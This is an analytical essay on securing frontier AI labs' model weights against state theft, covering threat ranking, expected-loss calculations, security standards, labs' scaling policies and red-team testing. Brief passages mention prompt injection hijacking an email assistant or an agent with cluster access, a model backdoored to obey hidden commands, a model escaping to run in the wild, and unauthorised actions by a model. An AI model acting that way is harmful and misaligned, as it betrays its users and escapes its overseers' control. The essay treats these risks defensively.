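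Many state attacks begin with ordinary mistakes. In 2020, US prosecutors charged four members of China's military with stealing the personal details of about 145 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. The hackers used a flaw in common web software about two months after its makers released a fix. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had read the emails of some of its senior leaders. The hackers had guessed the password of an old test account that had no second log-in check.

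Some invented figures show how much routine work could help against such an attacker. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of reaching a lab's weights through known flaws and weak log-ins, a 10% chance through zero-days and a 10% chance through an insider. If the three are independent, its overall chance of success is

1 − (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 43%.

If the lab eliminated the first route, the state's chance would fall to 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%. The lab would have removed more than half the danger without doing anything special about spies. It would also have forced the state to use rarer tools that the state may prefer to save, since using them risks exposing them.

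But further patching would not reduce the 19%, which would probably rise as the state put more effort into the remaining routes. An insider such as Linwei Ding, the engineer who stole Google's trade secrets, may not need a software flaw.

Supply-chain attacks can even make good security habits harmful. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, a program that many companies and government agencies used to manage their networks. Customers who installed the updates promptly, as security staff usually advise, also installed the backdoor.

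Lists of known flaws also help least against the first attacks on a flaw. Cybersecurity agencies in the United States and allied countries publish an annual list of the flaws attackers exploit most often. Most of the top flaws on the 2023 list were first exploited as zero-days, compared with fewer than half the year before. Organisations that patched quickly would have avoided the later attacks, but a state with a zero-day and a short list of targets could have finished its attacks before a patch existed.

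Ordinary security is therefore the right place for a badly protected lab to start, and the reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that even the leading labs still have some of this work to do. As a lab improves, ordinary security becomes a worse guide, because more of the remaining danger comes from attacks that ordinary criminals rarely use.

### Are stolen weights worth much?

Another defence of current priorities is that a thief would gain less from model weights than people assume. Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists possible motives and raises doubts about several of them.

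| What a thief might do with the weights | Banerjee's view |
|---|---|
| Sell access to the model | Unprofitable; a state such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with the lab on price |
| Learn how the lab trains its models | Of limited use; the weights reveal the architecture but not much else |
| Sell the weights to another government | Could fetch over $100 million, but perhaps far less if similar models are free |
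| Remove the safeguards and misuse the model | A real motive, for surveillance or weapons development, for example |
| Use an unreleased model to speed up AI research | Valuable if the model speeds up research a lot |
| Publish the weights for ideological reasons | Unlikely for a state, because it would reveal the theft |

The doubt about the price of a stolen model depends on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Banerjee argues that a buyer gains little from a stolen frontier model if open models are only a couple of months behind.

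This could greatly reduce the harm from theft and still leave it large. Suppose the $50 billion in the invented example assumed that thieves would have a year's lead over open models, and that the harm is proportional to the lead. With a three-month lead, the harm would be $12.5 billion. At a 2% yearly chance of theft, the expected loss would be $250 million a year, still 25 times the loss from the account hijacks.

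A thief could also steal an unreleased model. Open models might be close behind labs' released models but much further behind the ones labs keep for their own use. Banerjee considers theft of such a model a serious danger if it would help a lagging country overtake the leader. The doubts about value are therefore a good reason to spend less on protecting old public models, but a weak reason to do so for new private ones.

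The hardware needed to run a model also limits who can use a stolen one. Johnson quotes Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, who says the computers running Anthropic's best models are "functionally supercomputers" that essentially exist only in data centres. Tait was arguing that a model could not escape and run itself in the wild, but an activist or a small gang that stole the weights would face the same problem. It would not stop a state with its own data centres.

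### Can labs protect weights at a bearable cost?

If a lab can't afford any defense that would stop a state, it might as well spend its money on problems it can solve. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, calls people who hold this view "security doomers". He takes their reasons seriously in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. The Stuxnet attack, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and few companies could withstand that kind of effort. If fewer employees have access to a model, fewer can help improve it. A lab that slowed its research by half would lose to its competitors. Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers American labs depend on.

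Brundage nevertheless thinks weights are a good target for protection because they are large and few people need to handle them. Nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers and repeat them to someone else, as a researcher could with an important idea. Most employees, like customers, can send a model questions and receive answers without direct access to the weights. A data centre could therefore let small answers out while blocking anything as large as the model.

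Brundage's plan requires several people to approve any transfer of the weights out of the data centre. Equipment at both ends of each cable would allow only certain kinds of data through, and guards would watch anyone who came near the chips. Teams of skilled attackers would repeatedly test these defences. The goal is to make stealing a model much more expensive than training one.

Brundage points out that other valuable secrets have stayed safe. The main certificate authorities routinely protect their private keys from theft, though criminals would love to have them. No terrorist has destroyed a city with a stolen nuclear weapon.

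Both comparisons have limits. An authority can keep a small key in a special device and use it only occasionally, whereas a popular model runs all day on thousands of chips. A stolen bomb would be missing from its store, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. A closer comparison may be the plans for the first atomic bombs, which Soviet spies copied in the 1940s despite heavy security. But those spies could carry the plans away on paper or in their heads, which a thief could not do with a model's weights.

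Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it, was also not ready for full-size models when Brundage wrote. Brundage wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing it, which would ease the problem of competition between labs.

Even if the doomers are right, the money shouldn't necessarily go to defenses against prompt injection. A government that expected thieves to succeed could instead prepare for the consequences, for instance by strengthening hospitals and power networks against attacks that use stolen models. This would be Schneier's emergency response applied to AI. The labs would have little incentive to pay for it.

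### Does worry about one threat reduce worry about another?

Even if demonstrated attacks get more attention than they deserve, they may not take it from anything else. The idea that they do resembles the finite pool of worry, a theory associated with the psychologist Elke Weber. In this theory, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others.

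The Covid-19 pandemic allowed researchers to test this. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021). Three of four measures of how serious residents considered climate change did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. During a strict lockdown, 55% said that climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid, while 33% said the opposite.

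Yet people talked about climate change much less. Its share of British tweets fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the pandemic's first six months. Tweets about Covid made up only about 1.5% of all tweets, so their addition to the total can't explain a drop that large.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco et al., 2023) found the same split in data from several countries, including the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. The paper suggests that people may have a finite pool of attention rather than of worry.

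Other results are mixed. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews studies in which economic recessions seemed to reduce concern about climate change, and a European experiment in which mentioning Covid or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policies. But a study of several European countries found that concern about the climate rose during the pandemic.

### An experiment on AI risks

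People who worry about AI have had a similar argument. Some critics say that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, mostly Americans. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines about existential risks, five about immediate risks, five about benefits, or none. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were, and how much impact those outcomes would have.

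Reading headlines about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines changed people's views of the immediate harms.

| View of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
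| AI is capable of causing them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 |
| They are likely | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 |
| They are likely | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 |
| They would have a large impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 |

Only the first change was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The only decrease narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

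This is good evidence against one kind of distraction, at least in the short term. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, advising readers to assume that claims of distraction are generally false. But Hoes and Gilardi asked whether imagined catastrophes distract people from present harms, and the worry about weight theft is the reverse. They also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, not how anyone spent money or time.

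### A security team's hours

People can worry more about one threat without worrying less about another, but an engineer can't work on both at once. If fixing reported flaws takes six members of a ten-person team, four are free for other work. If reports increase and fixing them takes nine, only one is free.

Something like this seems to have happened at Microsoft in 2026. Techdirt reports that in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents. The model was finding bugs faster than engineers could fix them. A manager urged staff to do as much as they could by May 31, when they expected outsiders to have caught up. This shows how a large number of demonstrable flaws can fill a team's time, but not which other work the engineers postponed or whether any of it concerned graver threats.

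Over a longer period, an organisation can hire more people or move them from other departments, as Anthropic did when it transferred about 150 product engineers in April. The American response to September 11 is an extreme case of a vivid attack increasing the total budget. Mueller and Stewart (2011) cite an estimate that by 2008 the United States was spending $15 billion more on homeland security than on fighting all crime. Spending on crime had not grown nearly as fast, but they don't report that it fell. The new money went mainly to the threat that had frightened people, so the attacks may have had little effect on spending against other threats.

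Imagined catastrophes might also divert attention from other threats. In 2016, Russian hackers stole emails from American political figures and leaked them during the presidential election, an attack that looked nothing like a cyber Pearl Harbor. Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Is 'Pearl Harbor' still a valid cyber metaphor?*, argue that years of worry about catastrophic attacks had made this one harder to see coming. They quote the security analyst James Lewis, who said that by concentrating on critical infrastructure the country had built "a cyber Maginot Line" that its opponents easily went around. This judgement is plausible, but it was made after the event, and neither they nor Lewis can show that officials less worried about power stations would have done more to protect politicians' emails.

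Claims of displacement are hard to prove or disprove without records of how people spent their time. They are more believable for a single team over a few weeks than for a whole company over several years.

### When reacting works

There is some mathematical support for defenders who follow the attacks they see. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models a computer system as a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is something an attacker might control, such as a web server or a database, and each arrow is a step from one point to another. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and the more the defender spends on a step, the more it costs an attacker to take.

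The attacker and the defender then play many rounds. In each, the attacker sees how the defender has divided the budget and then chooses a route. The defender sees the route afterwards and gradually moves money to the steps on it. This defender knows nothing about steps that nobody has used yet, or about what the attacker wants.

Barth and colleagues compared this defender with an ideal planner who knows the whole system in advance but must choose one division of the budget and keep it. They proved that the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender approaches the profit against the planner. If all steps are equally hard to defend, the gap after *T* attacks is at most

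*B* × [√(ln *E* ÷ 2*T*) + (ln *E* + 1) ÷ *T*],

where *B* is the budget and *E* is the number of steps. For a system with 38 steps, the limit falls as follows:

| Attacks so far | Largest possible gap, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 5% |

With eight attacks or fewer, the formula's upper limit on the gap is more than 100% of the budget. The gap can't be larger than the budget anyway, so the proof guarantees nothing. In the invented example, a firm with 200 account hijacks a year would reach 1,000 in five years. A lab with a 2% chance of having its weights stolen each year would take 450 years on average to experience nine thefts.

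Reacting can also beat planning when the planner is wrong about what attackers want. Suppose there are ten possible targets and attackers care about only one. A planner who doesn't know which one may guard all ten equally, wasting nine tenths of the budget. A reactive defender learns which one it is from the first few attacks. Barth and colleagues still advise defenders to consider all past attacks, giving less weight to older ones, rather than overreact to the latest.

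The proof assumes that the defender sees each attack, survives it and can move the budget freely afterwards. Barth and colleagues say that reacting is a poor defence against catastrophes, because there is no "next round" to use the lesson in. These assumptions and the need for many attacks give four practical conditions.

| Condition | Hijacked email assistants | State theft of frontier weights |
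|---|---|---|
| Attacks are frequent | Yes | Probably not |
| Defenders can see when they fail | Often, though some leaks go unnoticed | Perhaps not for years |
| The loss from one attack is limited | Usually | Possibly not |
| Defenders have time to recover | Yes; the vendor can release a fix | Not fully; the lab can't take back a copy |

A lab can improve its position on some of these conditions. Better monitoring would let it detect failed theft attempts and learn from them. It can't do much about the last condition, because some defences, such as isolated networks, take years to build and would come too late if the lab waited for a theft.

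An attack can also stop meeting the conditions without becoming more sophisticated. A prompt injection that usually exposes one person's mailbox could be catastrophic if it worked on an AI agent with access to a lab's computing cluster. A company that has dealt with hundreds of hijacked email assistants would know a lot about how the attack works, but it could infer very little from its past losses about how much damage a hijacked agent with that access could do.

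## How can a lab rank threats by catastrophic potential?

Engineers who protect power grids and nuclear plants start with the outcomes that would do the most harm and work back to what an attacker would have to do to cause them, because they can't wait for disasters to learn what to guard against. A frontier lab could rank threats to its model weights the same way. This would give it a better ranking than a list of past incidents would, but the lab would still have to work out how much each defence is worth.

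### Working back from the worst outcome

The Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering for power companies and other essential services. *Countering Cyber Sabotage*, a 2021 book by Andrew Bochman and Sarah Freeman, describes the method. It assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will eventually get into a system, so staff don't try to estimate the chance of a break-in. Its four phases are consequence prioritisation, system-of-systems analysis, consequence-based targeting, and mitigations and protections.

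Consequence prioritisation means listing the worst events an attacker could cause and scoring how bad each would be. For a lab that stores model weights, the list might begin like this:

| Event | Harm to people outside the lab | Could the lab undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A state secretly copies an unreleased model | Possibly catastrophic | No |
| An attacker secretly alters a model so that it obeys hidden commands | Possibly catastrophic | Yes, if it notices in time |
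| An attacker deletes every copy of a model | Small | Yes, by training it again |
| Criminals hijack customers' accounts | Moderate | Mostly |

Losing every copy of a model might cost a lab more money than anything else in the table. A lab that scored only its own losses could therefore rank deletion first, even though deletion would do little harm to other people.

In the system-of-systems analysis, staff map everything that the worst events depend on. For weight theft, this includes the servers that run the model, the backups, the encryption keys, the administrators' accounts, the cloud company's technicians and the suppliers of software updates. A lab might discover that a researcher left a copy of the weights on a test machine.

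In consequence-based targeting, a lab plans an attack as the attacker would, from first step to last. One plan might begin with a bribed technician and another with a malicious software update, but if both send the model's weights out over the network, a limit on outgoing data would slow both.

For mitigations and protections, engineers try to make the worst event physically impossible. A power company might fit a mechanical device that stops a turbine from spinning too fast, whatever the control software tells it to do. A lab could use a connection that physically can't carry more than a set amount of data. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and will be out of date in a year. For copying it to take the whole year, the limit would have to be

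(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8) ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 500,000 bits per second.

At four bytes per token, the connection could still carry about 16,000 tokens a second, or roughly 300 conversations at 50 tokens a second each. That is enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot, so such limits suit unreleased models best. The limits would need to be stricter if a thief could compress the weights before sending them.

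The method depends on staff thinking of the right events at the start. It also leaves out probability, so it can identify the worst events but not how much the lab should spend to prevent them.

### Fixing the attacker in advance

Nuclear regulators tell plant owners which attackers to prepare for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls its description of these attackers the design basis threat. The public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die, with automatic weapons, explosives and possibly help from an employee. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Details such as the number of attackers are secret. A plant's owner must pay for guards even if nobody has attacked the plant before.

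A regulator could, for example, require frontier labs to show that they can withstand an attack by 50 skilled hackers with two years to work, three zero-days and one recruited employee. A lab would not first have to agree with anyone on how likely such an attack was.

The regulator would still have to judge which attackers are plausible, and companies could try to influence its decision. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had removed some weapons from the attack its staff proposed that plants prepare for, after the nuclear industry objected. The auditors said this created the appearance that the commission had considered what the industry could reasonably defend against, rather than only what attackers might do.

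Demonstrated attacks have influenced the design basis threat too. The commission added vehicle bombs in 1994, after terrorists bombed the World Trade Center and an intruder drove a car into the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It strengthened the design basis threat again after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

American nuclear plants also don't have to withstand an attack by an enemy state, because the rules leave that to the government. This makes sense for a military assault, but states spy on companies in peacetime. If a regulator copied the exemption for AI labs, the labs wouldn't have to defend against the attackers who could do the most harm with stolen weights.

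### What the labs promise

Frontier labs mostly decide for themselves which attackers to withstand. They already rank threats by potential harm, in the sense that their safety frameworks call for more security as models become more dangerous, whether or not anyone has tried to steal one. However, they have been more cautious about promising to act on this ranking.

| Lab and version | Security for the most dangerous models | Allowance for competition |
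|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Recommends about SL4 for the whole industry, but does not promise to reach it alone | Makes some commitments only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are also safe |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Requires strong controls before release, and safeguards during development for "critical" capabilities | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
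| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommends about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research | Said in 2025 that its adoption of such measures may depend on whether others adopt them |

OpenAI says it would relax its requirements only after confirming that the risks had changed and announcing the decision publicly, and that it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind ties its recommendations most closely to RAND's scale. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 for those that substantially speed up AI research.

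Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to argue convincingly that theft would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a top-tier state backed the thief. It expects this to require about SL4, which RAND designed to stop ordinary state operations but not the top-priority ones that such a model might attract. Anthropic's own plans at this stage include research into extreme security and close monitoring of its AI development, but it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

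Anthropic acknowledges that its previous policy committed it to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. In May 2025, it had already excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard covers. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

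The February policy replaced the old commitment with three that depend on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly the first to develop a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, it will delay further work until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its rivals with such models can make that argument, it will match their protections and delay its work if necessary. If one rival adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its work.

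None of these commitments requires a delay when rivals are close behind and poorly protected, which is roughly the situation that the security reviews reported in December 2026 described. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That is a good reason not to promise a long pause, since a thief could steal a similar model from another lab, but a weaker reason not to promise particular defences that would slow the lab only slightly. In June, Anthropic published a proposal for a legal duty on all large developers to maintain security "scaled to the consequences of compromise", which would put less pressure on any one lab.

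thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now only has to produce an argument for safety that it finds convincing itself, and so has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Yet the company does sometimes accept costs that its policy doesn't clearly require. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay to a new model's release and limits on its use by employees, to allow time for better safeguards. The delay was meant to prevent misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. It does less about theft, because the weights already exist and a spy could copy them before the release.

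### Starting with what takes years

A lab can change a password rule in a day, but it may need years to build a secure data centre. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) therefore begin their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* with buildings, hardware and staff. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security specialists from labs, governments and data-centre companies. The draft's contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it.

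The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) works like a voluntary design basis threat. It is written for defense against an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. After a revision in June, it had 43 requirements.

To stop such an attacker, a lab would do its research on a network with no outside connection. It would keep the weights in "weight enclaves" within that network. Each enclave would be in a single building, and its computers would run only code the lab had tested and approved. A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if other defences failed. Staff would have to carry any data over that limit between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

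The chips would also have to protect the weights from the rest of the computer. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial chipmakers don't design their products to resist physical attacks. New chip features take years to develop, so labs have to ask for them early.

A company may not be able to buy solutions to two of the hardest problems. Private background checks might be inadequate without a government's help, and nobody can reliably detect malicious training data planted by a sophisticated attacker.

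Even a lab that doesn't need SL5 yet may have good reason to prepare for it. Take the earlier invented example of weight theft, with a 2% yearly chance and $50 billion of harm. Suppose SL5 would cut the yearly chance to 0.2%, saving $900 million a year in expected harm. An unprepared lab would need three years to reach it, but a prepared one would need six months. If there is a 30% chance that the lab will one day need SL5, preparing now is worth

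0.3 × 2.5 years × $900 million = $675 million

to society. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, uses similar reasoning to propose a national programme that would give the American government and companies the option of SL5 without requiring them to adopt it immediately.

Anthropic's experience suggests that preparing will be hard. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed a project on extreme security so that the same staff could make many smaller improvements across the company. It thought these would do more for safety, and early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would slow its work. It planned to start running models in isolated environments soon, but had given less attention to the matching physical protections.

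The labs' industry group puts less emphasis on new methods. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that new AI capabilities don't require new security practices, and that many important defences are familiar, such as access controls and continuous monitoring. The SL5 draft also builds on an existing government standard, so the two views overlap. But familiar practices are not enough when a defence depends on a chip that nobody has designed yet.

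### Protecting ideas as well as weights

A spy might prefer to steal a lab's methods. Stolen weights gradually fall behind newer models, whereas a better way of training can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's framework to cover these ideas. They cite evidence that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a year, this is a gain of

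2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times.

At that rate, a rival with 100,000 chips that stole a year's worth of ideas could do what would otherwise take about 280,000.

Ideas are much harder to protect than weights, because a researcher can explain the important part in conversation. The study lists 44 ways to steal ideas, and its experts thought that human methods, such as getting employees to talk, were highly feasible for every group of attackers, including amateurs.

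Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for ideas. The lowest two mostly require good practice that many labs may already follow, and the third adds formal programmes to detect insider threats. The fourth and fifth could mean working in shielded rooms, vetting staff to government standards and restricting researchers' travel. The higher levels rely mainly on dividing knowledge so that few people know the whole method, which protects secrets but makes it harder for colleagues to learn from one another.

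The study leaves each lab to decide which level it needs. A lab might choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its ideas if it thought spies were more likely to go after the weights. But it should consider both kinds of theft when it lists its worst events. Otherwise it could spend heavily on protecting its weights while a spy steals the ideas for making better ones.

### From ranking to spending

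In the invented example, account hijacks (Threat A) have an expected loss of $10 million a year. Weight theft (Threat B) ranks above them even if its yearly chance is well below 2%. The next table shows how much a defence would save by halving that chance, for several starting values.

| Yearly chance of B | Expected loss per year | Saved by halving the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | $25 million |
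| 0.4% | $200 million | $100 million |
| 2% | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 10% | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |

B's expected loss is always at least five times A's, but a defence that costs $100 million a year still breaks even only at 0.4%. Two people could agree that B is the greater threat and still reasonably disagree about whether to pay for the defence.

The decision also depends on how well the defence works. The next table compares three ways to spend money when B has a 2% chance of occurring each year.

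| Measure | Yearly cost | Expected harm prevented | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the number of hijacks | $1 million | $5 million | $5.00 |
| Cut B's chance from 2% to 1% | $100 million | $500 million | $5.00 |
| Cut B's chance from 2% to 1.9% | $100 million | $50 million | $0.50 |

The first two measures prevent the same amount of harm per dollar, so a lab with $101 million should buy both. A lab that had only $100 million and couldn't buy part of a defence should choose the larger one, because it would prevent $495 million more harm. The third measure is a waste of money, even though it targets the greater threat.

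Economists call this comparing marginal benefits, the benefits of the next dollar spent. Anthropic seems to have reasoned similarly when it postponed its work on extreme security. Outsiders can't tell whether it was right, because it hasn't published estimates of how much either project would reduce the risk.

### The trouble with risk matrices

Many organisations rank threats with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and harm on the other. Staff often score both from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. Suppose a likelihood of 5 means more than once a year and 1 means less than once in 20 years, while a harm of 2 means $10,000 to $100,000 and 5 means anything over $10 million. The hijacks score 5 × 2 = 10 and weight theft scores 1 × 5 = 5. The hijacks score twice as high even though their expected loss is a hundredth as large, partly because a $50 billion loss gets the same harm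 score as an $11 million one.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when the more likely threats are also the less harmful ones. In an example with figures adapted from his, a matrix covers yearly chances from 0 to 100% and losses up to $100 million, and divides each range in half. A threat with a 60% chance of a $15 million loss counts as medium because its likelihood is in the upper half. One with a 40% chance of a $35 million loss counts as low because both its figures are in the lower half, even though its expected loss is $14 million and the first threat's is $9 million.

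Cox's criticism matters here because the worst attacks are often the rarest. A lab could avoid the largest errors by making each step on both scales represent a factor of ten and adding the scores instead of multiplying them. Recording the estimates themselves would be better still, since a score of 5 doesn't show how uncertain they are.

### Tiny chances and invented numbers

Ranking threats by expected loss can put a far-fetched disaster level with a realistic threat if the imagined damage is large enough. If a planner imagines a disaster that would destroy $1 quadrillion of wealth and gives it a yearly chance of one in a million, its expected loss is $1 billion, the same as for weight theft at 2%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates this with a story about an unarmed mugger who gets a wallet by promising an enormous reward. However unlikely the victim thinks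 the promise is, the mugger can raise the reward enough to make up for it.

One test is to ask how much a defence would have to lower a threat's yearly chance to justify its cost. Spending $1 million on the planner's disaster would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance by one in a billion, but nobody could tell whether it had. Spending $100 million on weight theft would have to lower the chance by 0.2 percentage points. That is also hard to measure, but experts can at least discuss which steps of a theft the defence would block.

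If the harm from weight theft were $5 billion instead of $50 billion and the yearly chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be only $5 million a year, half that of the hijacks. The ranking is therefore less certain than the table suggests, and a careful lab would give ranges for both the harm and the chance. To calculate expected loss, it should use the average chance rather than the midpoint of the range. If every tenfold step between 0.1% and 10% seems equally likely to contain the true chance, the midpoint on that scale is 1%, but the average is about 2.1% because the higher possibilities raise it more than the lower ones reduce it.

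### Reserved budgets and triggers

Even a good ranking may have little effect if the money keeps going to urgent work. A lab could reserve part of its security budget for rare catastrophes and forbid managers from spending it on reported flaws. A reserve might have kept Anthropic's extreme-security project on schedule in May. It might also have prevented the company from moving staff to more useful work, so a lab should review the reserve's size regularly.

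Some of the reserve could pay for trials. Suppose a $100 million defence is equally likely to cut B's yearly chance from 2% to 1% or only to 1.9%. Buying it without a trial would prevent $275 million of expected harm, for an expected net gain of $175 million. If a trial could reveal how well the defence worked, the lab would buy the defence only if it achieved the larger cut, raising the expected net gain to $200 million. The trial would therefore be worth up to $25 million.

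A lab can also decide in advance what would make it strengthen its defences. Such a trigger makes an expensive decision harder to put off, but only if people can agree on when it has happened. One of Anthropic's triggers is AI doubling the rate of AI progress. In its policy's example, progress normally multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by nine each year, so doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one and multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

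Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10 Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. Five days earlier, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen private data, so even well-informed people can disagree about whether a threshold has been met.

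Anthropic's decision to count expected models is sensible, because defences take time to build. It currently aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, almost eight months after it said it had met the threshold. Labs can also use forecasts to act earlier. Meserole notes that in early 2025 researchers predicted models would score 87% on a software engineering test in early 2026, and that the leading models scored around 80% when that date came.

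A trigger for constructing a new building has to come even earlier. According to Thiergart and colleagues, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If a lab needs three years to build a secure facility for them, it would have had to start in 2025.

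## How can defences be tested against attacks nobody has shown?

In March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator using only commands from a computer. The commands repeatedly disconnected the generator from the power grid and reconnected it out of step, which wrenched the machine each time. Pieces of rubber flew off, smoke poured out, and the generator stopped for good. The Department of Homeland Security sponsored the experiment, known as the Aurora test. No one had publicly reported such an attack on a power company.

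Engineers already knew that reconnecting a generator out of step could damage it. The test showed that an attacker could cause this damage through software alone. It didn't show how likely such an attack was, or whether an outsider could break into a real power company's network, because the testers started with access to the controls.

Officials responded quickly. In June 2007, NERC, the organisation that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, warned power companies and recommended protective measures. CNN broadcast a video of the test in September, and Congress held hearings. But the recommendations were not compulsory, and in 2008 members of Congress accused NERC of misleading them about how many companies had acted. NERC issued new recommendations in 2010 and asked companies to keep reporting their progress. The engineer Joe Weiss has long complained that few companies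 installed the hardware that would block the attack.

VeriSign could stop using MD5 for RapidSSL in a day, but power companies had to fit new equipment at many sites. The government also restricted the technical details, which made it harder for engineers to judge whether their generators were at risk. A convincing test can therefore draw attention to a rare threat without getting anyone to pay for the defence.

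### Imitating a particular attacker

Banks test their defences more routinely. In 2014 the Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme in which security specialists attack a bank's live systems using the methods of particular criminals or states. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms chosen by regulators to undergo such a test, normally at least every three years.

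Under the European rules, a test works roughly like this:

1. A small team at the bank chooses which critical services to test, and the regulator approves the choice. The bank's defenders don't know about the test.
2. Specialists study who might attack the bank and how, and write realistic scenarios.
3. Testers spend at least 12 weeks trying to carry out those scenarios.
4. The testers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank plans its repairs.

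If the testers get stuck, the bank can help them past an obstacle, for example by giving them a log-in, so that they can test the defences behind it. This would be especially useful at a frontier lab. A state may be willing to spend years getting into a lab's network, and testers who can't get in within 12 weeks would otherwise learn nothing about the defences closer to the weights.

The Bank of England publishes summaries of CBEST findings without naming the banks. Common problems include weak passwords, badly configured systems, staff with more access than they need, and staff who fall for tricks. CISA reported that in 2023 its testers imitated a state attacker against a US federal agency, which failed to notice them for about five months. They got in through a known flaw that the agency had not yet patched.

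These results show that tests find serious weaknesses, including ordinary ones that a state could use. It is harder to show that tests prevent attacks. Regulators choose the most important banks for testing, so comparing them with untested banks could be misleading.

A lab could copy much of this method, but it would need a government's help to write realistic scenarios about foreign spies, whereas a bank can hire a private company to study criminal gangs. Like Rosen, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* recommends that the US government brief the labs on these threats. It warns that Chinese hackers might otherwise know more about the labs' unreleased models than American officials do.

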